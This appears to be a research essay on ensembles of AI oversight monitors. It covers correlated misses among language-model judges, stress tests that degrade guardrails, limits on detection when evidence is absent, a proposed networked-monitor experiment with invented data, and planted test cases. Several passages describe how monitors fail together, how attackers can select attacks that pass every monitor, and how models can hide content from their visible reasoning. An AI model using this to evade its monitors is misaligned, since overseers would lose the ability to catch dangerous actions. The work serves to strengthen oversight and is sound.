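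| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Using models from different families reduced only the half of false agreement that came from correlated errors, and reduced that half by about a fifth. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the particular models mattered far more than whether they were related. When probes and written answers gave the answer "true" at matched rates, false agreement was 9.1% for probes and 13.3% for written answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated.

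At the same correlation, more accurate monitors owe a larger share of their joint misses to correlation rather than chance. If two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their correlation is 0.36, both would miss 4.0% of cases by chance, and correlation adds 5.8%. If each misses 5%, the chance figure is 0.25% and correlation adds 1.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut joint misses by 16% for the weaker pair and 24% for the stronger one. Using families that fail differently is therefore worth more to someone with accurate monitors than one would judge from the 9.8% and 8.9%, provided that the correlation falls as much.

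### Do more capable models share more mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its own group. Accuracy alone makes models look alike. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure of similarity allows for this:

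similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions did not seem to explain the rise. Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This is a reason to compare a monitor's errors with those of the agent as well as those of the other monitors.

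*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, so a list of shared parts would not have linked them.

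The 60% can't be converted into a joint miss rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is wrong and the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor judging a dangerous action can be wrong only by failing to flag it, so for monitors the second chance is always 100% and only the first can vary.

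Newer models still share many errors, but it is less clear that the trend has continued. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and writes that the strongest models "increasingly fail together" on open-ended tasks. But Chen tested one pool of models at one time, so the results are better evidence that shared failure persists than that it is growing. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best judge from each developer raised the average correlation from 0.39 to about 0.44. That fits the trend, but only two judges were dropped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that the four strongest of 15 models gave very similar answers despite coming from four developers. The comparison included correct answers, however, so accurate models would have looked alike even if their errors differed.

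Even if the trend holds, joint misses may not become more common. Suppose that two monitors' miss rates fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Joint misses then fall from 3.7% of dangerous cases to 2.6%, but the share of the first monitor's misses that the second one catches also falls, from 63% to slightly less than half.

### When panels beat their members

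A panel can be useful even if its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) paired each of seven models with three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as a laptop stand being silver. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote still matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. Three models from different developers also did better than one model with three prompts, at 91.8% compared with 89.9%.

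The comparison favours the panel because the final labels depended partly on it. Scarinci and colleagues automatically accepted the original label when the panel's majority agreed with it, and an expert decided only the other 11% of cases. A single judge that correctly disagreed with an automatically accepted label would have been marked wrong. The effect is probably small, since an expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned only 12.

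Agreement between models can also show which answers to trust. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the same problems without seeing each other's work. On 500 mathematics problems, all four agreed on 85%, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were correct. On graduate-level science questions, only 77% of the unanimous answers were correct. Some of the shared mistakes happened because every model applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

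Liu's results also support using different models instead of several copies of one. Repeated attempts by a single model had an error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On 30 competition problems, the four models' most common answer was right 70% of the time, while the most common answer from 32 attempts by one model was right 43% of the time.

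But the mathematics results are much too encouraging for monitoring. They depend on wrong answers being scattered, and Liu's formula makes this clear. The chance that all M models agree on the same wrong answer is

sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where p is the chance that a model solves a given problem and s is the chance that a model that gets it wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. The second factor is the joint failure probability from the common load model and the difficulty function, E[θⁿ], in different notation. The first factor is new. If s is 0.5, four models that are all wrong agree on the same wrong answer only one time in 16, and the other 15 times their disagreement gives the problem away. For monitors that can only flag or not flag, s is 1. Every joint miss is unanimous, and it looks exactly like a harmless case.

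Other panels did worse than their best member. Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while the majority vote was correct on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen tested all 455 trios of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than its best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones.

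Much of the difference between these results comes from how unequal the panel members were in accuracy. The legal panel included models that were right only 58% of the time, and weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Liu also notes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. The effective number of votes does not measure this inequality. It was 2.2 for Kohli's panel and 2.6 for Scarinci's, but only Scarinci's panel clearly beat all its members.

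These comparisons all use majority votes. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote cannot use this because nobody knows which model to believe. Monitors under the any-flag rule do not have that problem because a flag from any one of them is enough.

The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because if 15 people guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. An experiment by Chen shows that the multiple-choice format can hide shared failures. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but every model failed 10 of them when the options were removed. Similarly, a monitor that flags half of all actions at random will flag about half the dangerous ones by chance, so joint misses mean little unless the assessor also holds the false-alarm rate fixed.

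### Why pairs of monitors cannot settle the question

The beta factor and common load examples matched on pairs of monitors but not on all five, and the mismatch can be even starker with three. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases, with every pair missing 4% together. The correlation is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33, for every pair, and the effective number is 1.8. These figures fit two very different ensembles:

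| Share of dangerous cases | Ensemble 1 | Ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor misses | 78% | 82% |
| Exactly one misses | 18% | 6% |
| Exactly two miss | 0% | 12% |
| All three miss | 4% | 0% |

In Ensemble 1, every pair of monitors shares misses on the same 4% of dangerous cases. In Ensemble 2, each pair shares misses on a different 4%. If one flag is enough to stop an action, Ensemble 1 misses 4% of dangerous cases and Ensemble 2 misses none. If stopping an action takes a majority vote, Ensemble 1 still misses 4%, but Ensemble 2 misses 12%.

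Chen proves that for three or more models, the pairwise figures do not determine how often all of them are wrong. That rate limits how well any combining rule can perform, because when every monitor misses a case, there is no flag for the rule to act on.

The effective number has the same weakness. It is about 3 in both the beta factor and the common load examples, although their joint miss rates are 0.76% and 0.07%. Liu's formula, which uses a different distribution of difficulty, gives about 0.04% for the same pairwise overlap. Treating the five monitors as three independent ones gives 0.05³, or about 0.01%, which is lower than all three rates. In Kohli's data, the same method overestimates joint errors. It predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 86 items, but all nine were wrong on only 51.

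Chen's data show a similar gap. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen then fitted the equivalent of a common load model with one normal distribution of stress, which predicted 2.1% using the latent correlation of 0.78. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the observed correlation of 0.53, which gave a prediction of 0.16%, or 32 times too low. The correctly fitted load model was accurate for pairs but increasingly underestimated joint failures as the group grew. Chen concludes that a few problems cause every model to fail at once. Mankamo's model for nuclear valves needed a second distribution of extreme loads for much the same reason.

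Some of those 17 failures probably come from the grading, though. A wrong label, or a grader that cannot read an answer, looks like a failure common to every model. Chen's best model scored 84% on problems from this set, while Liu's four-model panel scored 96% on the full set. One model in Liu's study, given twelve attempts at each problem, answered 98.6% of them correctly at least once.

An assessor should therefore read every case that all the monitors missed before counting it. Manrique and colleagues read their hardest questions and found one with a self-contradictory answer option and others that depended on a document the models had not received. In a test of monitors, the assessor should discard the contradictory case but keep those with a missing document if the monitors would also lack it in real use, because its absence is then a shared cause of failure.

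### From benchmark questions to monitors

Most of these studies tested judges on benchmark questions under ordinary conditions, not agent monitors under stress. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for misbehaviour, describes the overall reliability of such monitors as "poorly understood". Anthropic's test of human testers and a classifier used real monitors, but only one pair.

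An assessor will probably also need more test cases than these studies suggest. Kohli found that the effective number stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. Monitors that miss 5% of dangerous cases would have to be tested on about 1,300 such cases to produce as many misses.

Nobody was trying to fool the judges, either. An attacker who can try many versions of an attack will keep the ones that get past every monitor, so joint misses could be far more common in real use than in a random set of test cases.

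Ordinary test cases can also make monitors look independent, as the common load example showed. If length were the only stress and every test transcript had the same moderate length, the five monitors' errors would show no correlation and their effective number would be five. With transcripts of all the lengths that occur in practice, the effective number would be about three.

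## Stress-testing the ensemble and comparing the two predictions

Measuring monitors under ordinary conditions shows how often they miss at only one level of stress. A stress test covers higher levels by making one shared condition steadily worse and counting the misses at each step. It can also help decide between the network model and the common load model, which make different predictions about monitors that can see one another's verdicts.

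The "conditions" row of the inventory lists possible stresses, such as transcript length, cases per hour, language and new kinds of task. The assessor should choose one that will occur in real use, affects every monitor and can be raised without changing anything else. Transcript length is the easiest to work with, because the assessor can surround one dangerous command with more and more harmless work. Doubling the length at each step takes a transcript from 5,000 words to 160,000 in five steps. The assessor should continue until the ensemble misses most dangerous cases, because otherwise the point of collapse stays unknown. Every step also needs harmless cases, to show whether the monitors have started flagging more or less of everything.

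### Stress that weakens the monitors

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran this kind of test on guardrail models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. They hid a short harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and doubled the total length seven times, from 256 words to 32,768. They tested 13 open models, two of them at two levels of strictness. On average, the share of harmful passages that a model missed rose from 27% to 77%.

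The average hides large differences. These are the miss rates of five of the stronger models, followed by what would happen if the five formed an ensemble and erred independently at each length:

| | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 8% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner | 12% | 22% | 37% | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 12% | 15% | 20% | 37% | 67% |
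| WildGuard | 14% | 24% | 86% | 98% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 31% |
| Calculated: a majority misses | 1.5% | 4% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Calculated: all five miss | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 5.7% |

WildGuard had almost stopped working by 4,096 words, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of harmful passages at the greatest length. Even with thresholds this far apart, the chance that all five models miss a harmful passage rises about 2,000-fold. The calculation assumes that the models don't influence each other and share no weakness beyond length, so a shared stress is enough to produce that rise.

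Part of WildGuard's collapse came from unreadable outputs, which Chen, Wu and Hu counted as errors. At 32,768 words, 40% of its outputs were unreadable. An operator would have to decide whether to treat an unreadable output as a flag.

The added harmless text caused more of the problem than length itself. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text, the average miss rate rose only from 15% to 33%. In a separate test of six models, showing them only the harmful passage raised the share they caught from 48% to 70%. These guardrails are mostly small and look for harmful text rather than dangerous actions, so we can infer little from their thresholds about where a stronger agent monitor would fail.

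### Stress that removes the evidence

A better monitor cannot help if dangerous and harmless records look the same. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied an AI service that sometimes reveals one customer's details to another. If the assistant states a delivery address, a monitor reading only that record may be unable to tell whose address it is.

Xu scored monitors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violating records they block and the share of clean records they approve. Guessing scores 50%. No monitor that reads a single record can do better than

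balanced accuracy = ½ + ½TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much clean and violating records differ. For any set of possible records, we can compare the chance that a clean record falls in the set with the chance that a violating one does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all such sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of record have the same distribution and 1 if they never look alike.

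The proof is short. Let A be the set of records that a monitor approves, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the chances that a clean record and a violating record fall in A. The monitor's balanced accuracy is

½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)],

and by definition the last difference cannot exceed TV. Suppose that a log shows only whether a transfer finished, and that transfers finish in 80% of clean cases and 30% of violating ones. Then TV is 0.5, and no monitor that reads only this log can score above 75%.

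The same limit applies to an ensemble whose members all read the same record, because the members and their combining rule together amount to one complicated monitor. Rearranging the bound makes it easier to use:

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV.

If TV is 0.9 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of clean records, at least 9% of violations will go undetected, however many monitors read the record. The five monitors in the earlier examples could each miss 5% of dangerous cases with 1% false alarms only if TV was at least 0.94.

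Xu tested nine models on records with a known TV. For a TV of zero, a program picked both customers' details at random from the same short list. All nine models scored close to 50%, the best possible score. For a TV of one, the leaked detail was always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these leaks, but the models averaged only 61%, so they also failed to use evidence available to them.

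When TV was one, adding one sentence to the prompt, an instruction to check whether the detail was of the right kind, raised the average of seven of the models from 59% to 84%. The sentence made no difference when TV was zero. This suggests a practical way to tell the two kinds of stress apart. If a clearer prompt or a shorter extract restores a monitor's accuracy, the evidence was there but the monitor had trouble using it. If nothing helps any of the monitors, the evidence is probably gone.

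Xu also lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64. Monitors that saw a single record with a TV of zero stayed within half a point of 50% throughout, because they were already at chance. Seven monitors then received a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points on long ones, where they were barely better than chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern, and the two monitors' results on short sessions showed no sign of the problem.

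These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer monitors may handle much longer sessions. But the difference between the two kinds of stress matters for any ensemble. If two of seven monitors collapse, a majority vote still has five working members, whereas evidence that disappears from a record all seven read is lost to every one of them, however different their thresholds are.

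### Visible reasoning as a shared stress

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this text as the most informative signal monitors currently have. It treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum that is not enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* likewise found that monitors did far worse when they saw only an agent's actions and final outputs.

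That source of evidence is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions from AISI, the result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

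An operator might not notice the decline. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on interviews with 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved.

An assessor can turn this into a stress test by hiding more and more of the agent's reasoning. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures the share of bad runs that monitors miss when they see an agent's reasoning and when it is hidden. Testing steps in between would show whether accuracy falls gradually. The assessor should run one version that deletes sentences at random and another that deletes the most incriminating ones first. An agent with something to hide would leave those out first, and losing three of them could matter more than losing half of the text.

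In an invented example, TV is 0.95 with the reasoning and 0.6 without it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the lowest possible miss rate rises from 4% to 39%, for one monitor or any number reading the same record. A rule engine that never read the reasoning would do no worse, so this stress is shared only among the monitors that depend on the reasoning.

### Languages, unfamiliar data and outages

Chen, Wu and Hu repeated their test on six models with other kinds of filler. As the length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful passages the models caught fell by 41 percentage points in ordinary chat, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese text, so the decline was not limited to Wikipedia text. The test doesn't show whether monitors would miss a dangerous instruction written in Chinese, because only the surrounding text changed.

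To test that, an assessor could translate the dangerous part too, starting with languages the monitors handle well and moving to those they handle badly. But languages have no natural order of difficulty, and one that is hard for one monitor may be easy for another. Unfamiliar tasks raise the same problem. The assessor can rank them by how little they resemble the cases used to develop the monitors, but should check whether the ranking predicts each monitor's misses.

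Outages are simpler to test, because the assessor can block one provider at a time in a test system and see which monitors stop returning verdicts. A partial outage, in which a growing share of requests time out, is a harder case. Simulating one shows whether the system passes the unfinished work to the remaining monitors and overloads them.

### An experiment to decide between the models

The network model and the common load model largely agree about monitors that work separately. To tell the models apart, the experiment must run the same monitors with and without connections:

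1. Run each monitor alone on labelled cases at every level of stress and record its miss rate.
2. Calculate how often the ensemble would miss at each level if the monitors erred independently at that level.
3. Combine the separate verdicts, case by case, and count the actual joint misses.
4. Connect the monitors, raise the stress through the same levels, lower it again, and count the joint misses in both directions.

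Transcripts of the same length can still differ in difficulty, so separate monitors may miss the same cases more often than the calculation predicts. Comparing the connected monitors directly with the calculation would mix this remaining shared difficulty with the effect of connecting them. The third step separates the two. The gap between steps 2 and 3 measures the shared difficulty, and the gap between steps 3 and 4 measures the effect of the connections.

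Connected monitors judge each case over three rounds. Each monitor gives a verdict, sees its neighbours' verdicts with a one-sentence reason for each, and may then change its own. A collapse can persist only if the monitors carry some information over from one case to the next. For example, each monitor could keep its neighbours' notes on the previous 20 cases.

| | Trade-off between node and network resilience | Common load model |
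|---|---|---|
| Where joint misses begin to rise | At higher stress once the monitors are connected | Same as without connections |
| How steeply they rise | More steeply | Same |
| When stress falls again | Misses stay high below the point of collapse | Misses fall back along the same curve |
| Random links instead of a ring, equal number of links | Later and more sudden collapse | No difference |

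By itself, a later rise is weak evidence for the trade-off, because monitors that exchange useful information should miss less anyway. The steeper collapse and the persistence are more distinctive of the trade-off.

The stress should weaken the monitors. If it instead removes evidence from a record that they all read, they cannot recover that evidence by exchanging notes, so they cannot give each other the support that the network model depends on. A longer record is therefore a better stress here than hidden reasoning.

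Five monitors are enough to test the first three predictions but not the fourth, because rings and random networks of that size hardly differ. Testing the link pattern would take something like 60 monitors, perhaps twelve versions of each of the five with different prompts. One network would be a ring in which each monitor links to the two nearest on either side, which gives 120 links. The other would have 120 links between random pairs, with four links per monitor. The average distance between monitors is about eight steps in the ring and about three in the random network.

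A third prediction could be better than either model's. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how often a single agent would share a social media post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it, and used the results to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 connected agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations in which a language model made every decision, but only if the measurements accounted for how many contacts each agent had. Agents that saw a fifth of their contacts share a post shared it themselves at most 1% of the time if they had 10 contacts, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, if they had 100.

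An equivalent test for monitors would show each one a case along with invented verdicts from its neighbours. With four neighbours, zero to four could say "fine", so there are five versions to test at each level of stress. At 200 queries per version, the number Baumann and Starnini used, six stress levels would take 6,000 queries per monitor. If a simulation built from these measurements matched the connected ensemble, an assessor could use it instead of Eom's equation.

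### Controls

Connecting monitors also gives them more text to read and more chances to reconsider, and either could change their verdicts. A sham connection controls for both by putting the monitors through the same three rounds with messages of the same length, but about a different case. Only the difference between the real and sham connections can be attributed to what the neighbours wrote about the case.

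The amount of communication also has to stay the same when the link pattern changes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that changing the pattern changes the volume of messages unless the experimenter fixes a budget. An equal total number of links is not quite enough, because a few hubs could hold most of them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how errors spread among agents, shows why this matters. In its simplified equations, an early error grows if

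βρ > δ

where β is the rate at which errors pass along a link, δ is the rate at which agents recover from them, and ρ is a number calculated from the wiring. If every monitor has exactly four links, ρ is 4 in both the ring and the random network. If one hub links to 59 others, ρ is about 7.7, although the average monitor has only two links. Giving every monitor four links therefore removes the effect of hubs and leaves only the pattern.

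Eom's locally rewired network is also a useful control. We could rewire about 30 links within one quarter of the ring and compare the result with a ring in which the same number of links can go anywhere. If the trade-off holds, the whole network should collapse suddenly only in the second case. The experiment should also test weaker and stronger connections, for example by showing verdicts with and without reasons, because strong coupling can make even a regular network collapse abruptly. If the two patterns gave the same result at only one connection strength, that would be weak evidence against the trade-off.

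The comparison also needs to control for false alarms, because monitors that share their suspicions may start to flag almost everything. The simplest way is to adjust each ensemble's cut-off until both have the same false-alarm rate on harmless cases.

Finally, the researchers should check the test cases with a program rather than rely on a language model's opinion. In an early version of Xu's test, two strong models judged that none of the 40 pairs of customer details gave anything away. A count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way. Correcting the problem overturned three of the study's findings. A length test could have a similar flaw if the longer transcripts happened to contain the more obvious attacks.

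### How many cases and runs

The test needs more cases to detect a smaller difference. Each condition needs about 200 dangerous cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joint misses from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 cases per condition, and a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. The any-flag rule needs far more cases than a majority vote because its joint misses are much rarer at low stress.

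If the monitors keep notes, one early mistake may affect hundreds of later verdicts, so a single pass up and down the scale is only one observation of a collapse, however many cases it contains. The experiment should repeat the whole pass about 20 times, with new cases drawn from a large pool each time. Eom averaged the main curves over 50 simulated networks for each setting.

This would be expensive with long transcripts. If five monitors each read 400 dangerous and 400 harmless cases at six lengths from 5,000 to 160,000 words, they return 24,000 verdicts but read more than a billion words. Xu's study used about 27,000 queries and cost only about $6, mainly because its records were short. A first version could save money by using small monitors that begin to fail at a few thousand words.

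### A worked example with invented data

All the numbers in this example are invented. Five monitors, A to E, work under a majority vote, and the stress is transcript length. Tested alone, they miss these shares of dangerous cases:

| Words | A | B | C | D | E | Majority misses, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
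| 20,000 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 26.9% |
| 80,000 | 95% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 73.1% |
| 160,000 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 95.4% |

To get the last column at 40,000 words, start with A and B. Both miss in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases, and then only one of C, D and E has to miss, which happens 40.15% of the time. Exactly one of A and B misses in 34% of cases, and then two of the others must miss, which happens 4.7% of the time. Neither misses in 3% of cases, and all three of the others then miss 0.15% of the time. The total is

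0.63 × 0.4015 + 0.34 × 0.047 + 0.03 × 0.0015 = 0.269.

The researchers now connect the monitors and carry out 20 runs, with 400 dangerous cases at each length. The table gives the average number of joint misses per 400 cases:

| Words | Predicted by independence | Observed, not connected | Connected, length rising | Connected, length falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
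| 20,000 | 16 | 26 | 6 | 210 |
| 40,000 | 108 | 116 | 22 | 340 |
| 80,000 | 292 | 284 | 371 | 388 |
| 160,000 | 381 | 377 | 396 | 396 |

The unconnected monitors stay fairly close to the prediction. They miss more cases together than predicted at short lengths and slightly fewer at the two longest. A modest amount of shared difficulty would produce this pattern under a majority vote. So length explains most of their joint failures, and the common load model works well for them.

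A model in which misses depend only on the current stress does not work for the connected monitors, because they miss very different numbers of cases at the same length. At 40,000 words, they miss 22 cases when the length is increasing and 340 when it is decreasing. Their joint misses also first exceed 5% of cases at 40,000 words instead of 20,000, and then jump by 349 cases in one step. The largest jump without connections is 168.

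Suppose connecting the monitors reduced joint misses at 40,000 words in all 20 runs. If connection made no difference, a result this one-sided would happen about once in 500,000 experiments.

The same verdicts would give very different results under the any-flag rule. If the monitors worked independently, all five would miss the same case only about 7 times in 400 at 80,000 words, because E still catches most cases. If the connected monitors were unanimous in 350 of their 371 joint misses, connecting them would have caused the any-flag ensemble to miss about 50 times as many cases at that length.

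The link pattern needs its own data. Suppose that, in the ring of 60, the share of monitors that miss rises from a quarter to three quarters between 25,000 and 90,000 words. In the random network, the same rise takes place between 60,000 and 70,000 words, and the locally rewired ring behaves much like the original one. That would complete the case for the trade-off. Other results would count against it:

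| Connected monitors, compared with the sham connection | Trade-off | Common load model |
|---|---|---|
| No difference at any length, in either direction | Refuted for these monitors | Supported |
| Fewer joint misses at every length | Refuted, since no collapse follows | Incomplete, since the monitors help one another |
| More joint misses at every length | Refuted, since the links give no support | Incomplete, since mistakes spread |
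| Later, steeper and persistent collapse, but the same for both link patterns | Supported for coupling but not for random links | Refuted for connected monitors |
| All four predicted effects | Supported | Refuted for connected monitors |

The first row requires precise data, because a small experiment could easily miss a real effect. With 20 runs of 400 cases, the uncertainty in the difference at 40,000 words would be about ±1.4 percentage points, and somewhat more if cases within a run affect one another.

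The common load model can also fail before anyone connects the monitors. Suppose the monitors missed 200 cases together, when we would expect 16 if they failed independently. Something besides length would then have to be making cases hard for all of them. That would refute the version of the model in which length is the only shared stress, but not the general model, because an assessor could add another shared stress.

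### Tests that come close

No published experiment seems to have run this design on monitors, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately. Chen, Wu and Hu raised a shared stress in steps, but their guardrails worked alone, and they never lowered the stress again to see whether its effects persisted. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) varied the links among eight debating agents from regular to random and compared how they reached agreement on problems such as school mathematics, but did not steadily worsen conditions. Baumann and Starnini predicted sudden cascades from measurements of single agents, but their simulations could not show recovery because an agent that had shared a post could never take it back.

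De Marzo and colleagues ran the closest test of persistence. They added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50, varied their number and opinion, and then removed them. On one question, 35 stubborn agents were enough to switch the group, which kept its new opinion after they were removed. On another, the group returned to its original opinion even after exposure to 225 of them. Groups switched close to the points predicted from single agents' responses. But every agent saw all the others' opinions, so the study cannot show whether the pattern of links between agents matters.

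## Detecting a joint failure in operation and recovering from it

In ordinary operation, unlike in a stress test, nobody knows in advance which actions are dangerous. When every monitor misses a dangerous action, the log shows no flags and full agreement, just as it would after a harmless one. An operator who treats agreement as a sign of health will therefore mistake a complete failure for strong evidence that the monitors are working.

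A monitor may also raise no alarms because it is broken. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a program that checks an AI agent's output for plausible but false content. During development, one version did nothing because of how it was connected, and nobody was alerted. The working version then raised no alarms in 12 days of live use. Wu had decided beforehand how to report such a result and gave the program's precision as undefined, because there were no alarms to assess.

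### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can solve this problem by itself. Leaving out constant differences between judges, each score is

score = true value + that judge's error.

Suppose we add any amount h to the true value and subtract h from every judge's error. The two changes cancel, so every score and every difference between scores stays the same. The amount h can vary from case to case, provided it averages zero.

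Suppose five monitors rate how suspicious an action is, and their scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The right score could be 0.20, with all the monitors close to it, or 0.90, with each one about 0.7 too low. The scores fit both possibilities equally well, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the action goes ahead either way.

Disagreement measures something else. If each error is a part c that all J judges share plus a separate part u, then

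variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. With five judges, Var(u) = 0.01 and no shared error, the average has an error variance of 0.002 and the disagreement is 0.008. Adding a shared error with variance 0.04 raises the average's error variance to 0.042, 21 times as high, but leaves the disagreement at 0.008.

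So the operator needs outside evidence, or an assumption about how the errors behave. Afrin and Shihab show that if a stronger model is used in place of the truth, its random errors look exactly like an error common to all the judges. Comparing the judges with two outside references solves this only if the references err independently. They tried two models from different families as references. The two ranked answers to school mathematics problems somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21).

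Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, studied a real system in which four language models looked for numerical limits in the debt agreements of 15,600 company filings. Gun then had two stronger models read a sample of the filings in full. About 5% of the filings that all four models had marked as having no limit did contain one. Gun traced all 16 misses in the main sample to rules the four models shared, such as which passages they received. In one case, all four models had found the limit, but a page break split the sentence, and a shared program that checked quotations rejected all four answers.

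Changing a shared rule also barely affected agreement. When Gun started counting documents attached to the filings, each model flagged 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more filings, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The stronger readers may share some errors too, so 5% is only an estimate. Still, this shows that a shared step before or after the monitors can cause a joint miss even when every monitor works correctly.

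### Planting cases with known answers

Reading a random sample of cleared actions, as Gun did with filings, works badly when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the ensemble misses 1% of those, a reviewer would have to read about a million actions to find one joint miss. Planting dangerous cases in the monitors' normal workload and counting how many get through takes much less effort.

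Safety engineers do something similar with equipment that rarely has to operate. A stuck emergency valve may go unnoticed for years, so engineers periodically run a proof test, which makes the equipment perform its safety function. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the longer equipment goes untested, the more likely it is to have a hidden dangerous fault. HSE also warns that tests sometimes miss certain faults.

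Airports provide the best evidence that planted cases can work in daily operation. Their X-ray systems insert images of weapons and bombs into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers who caught more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. About 100 images per officer gave a reasonably reliable score, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them.

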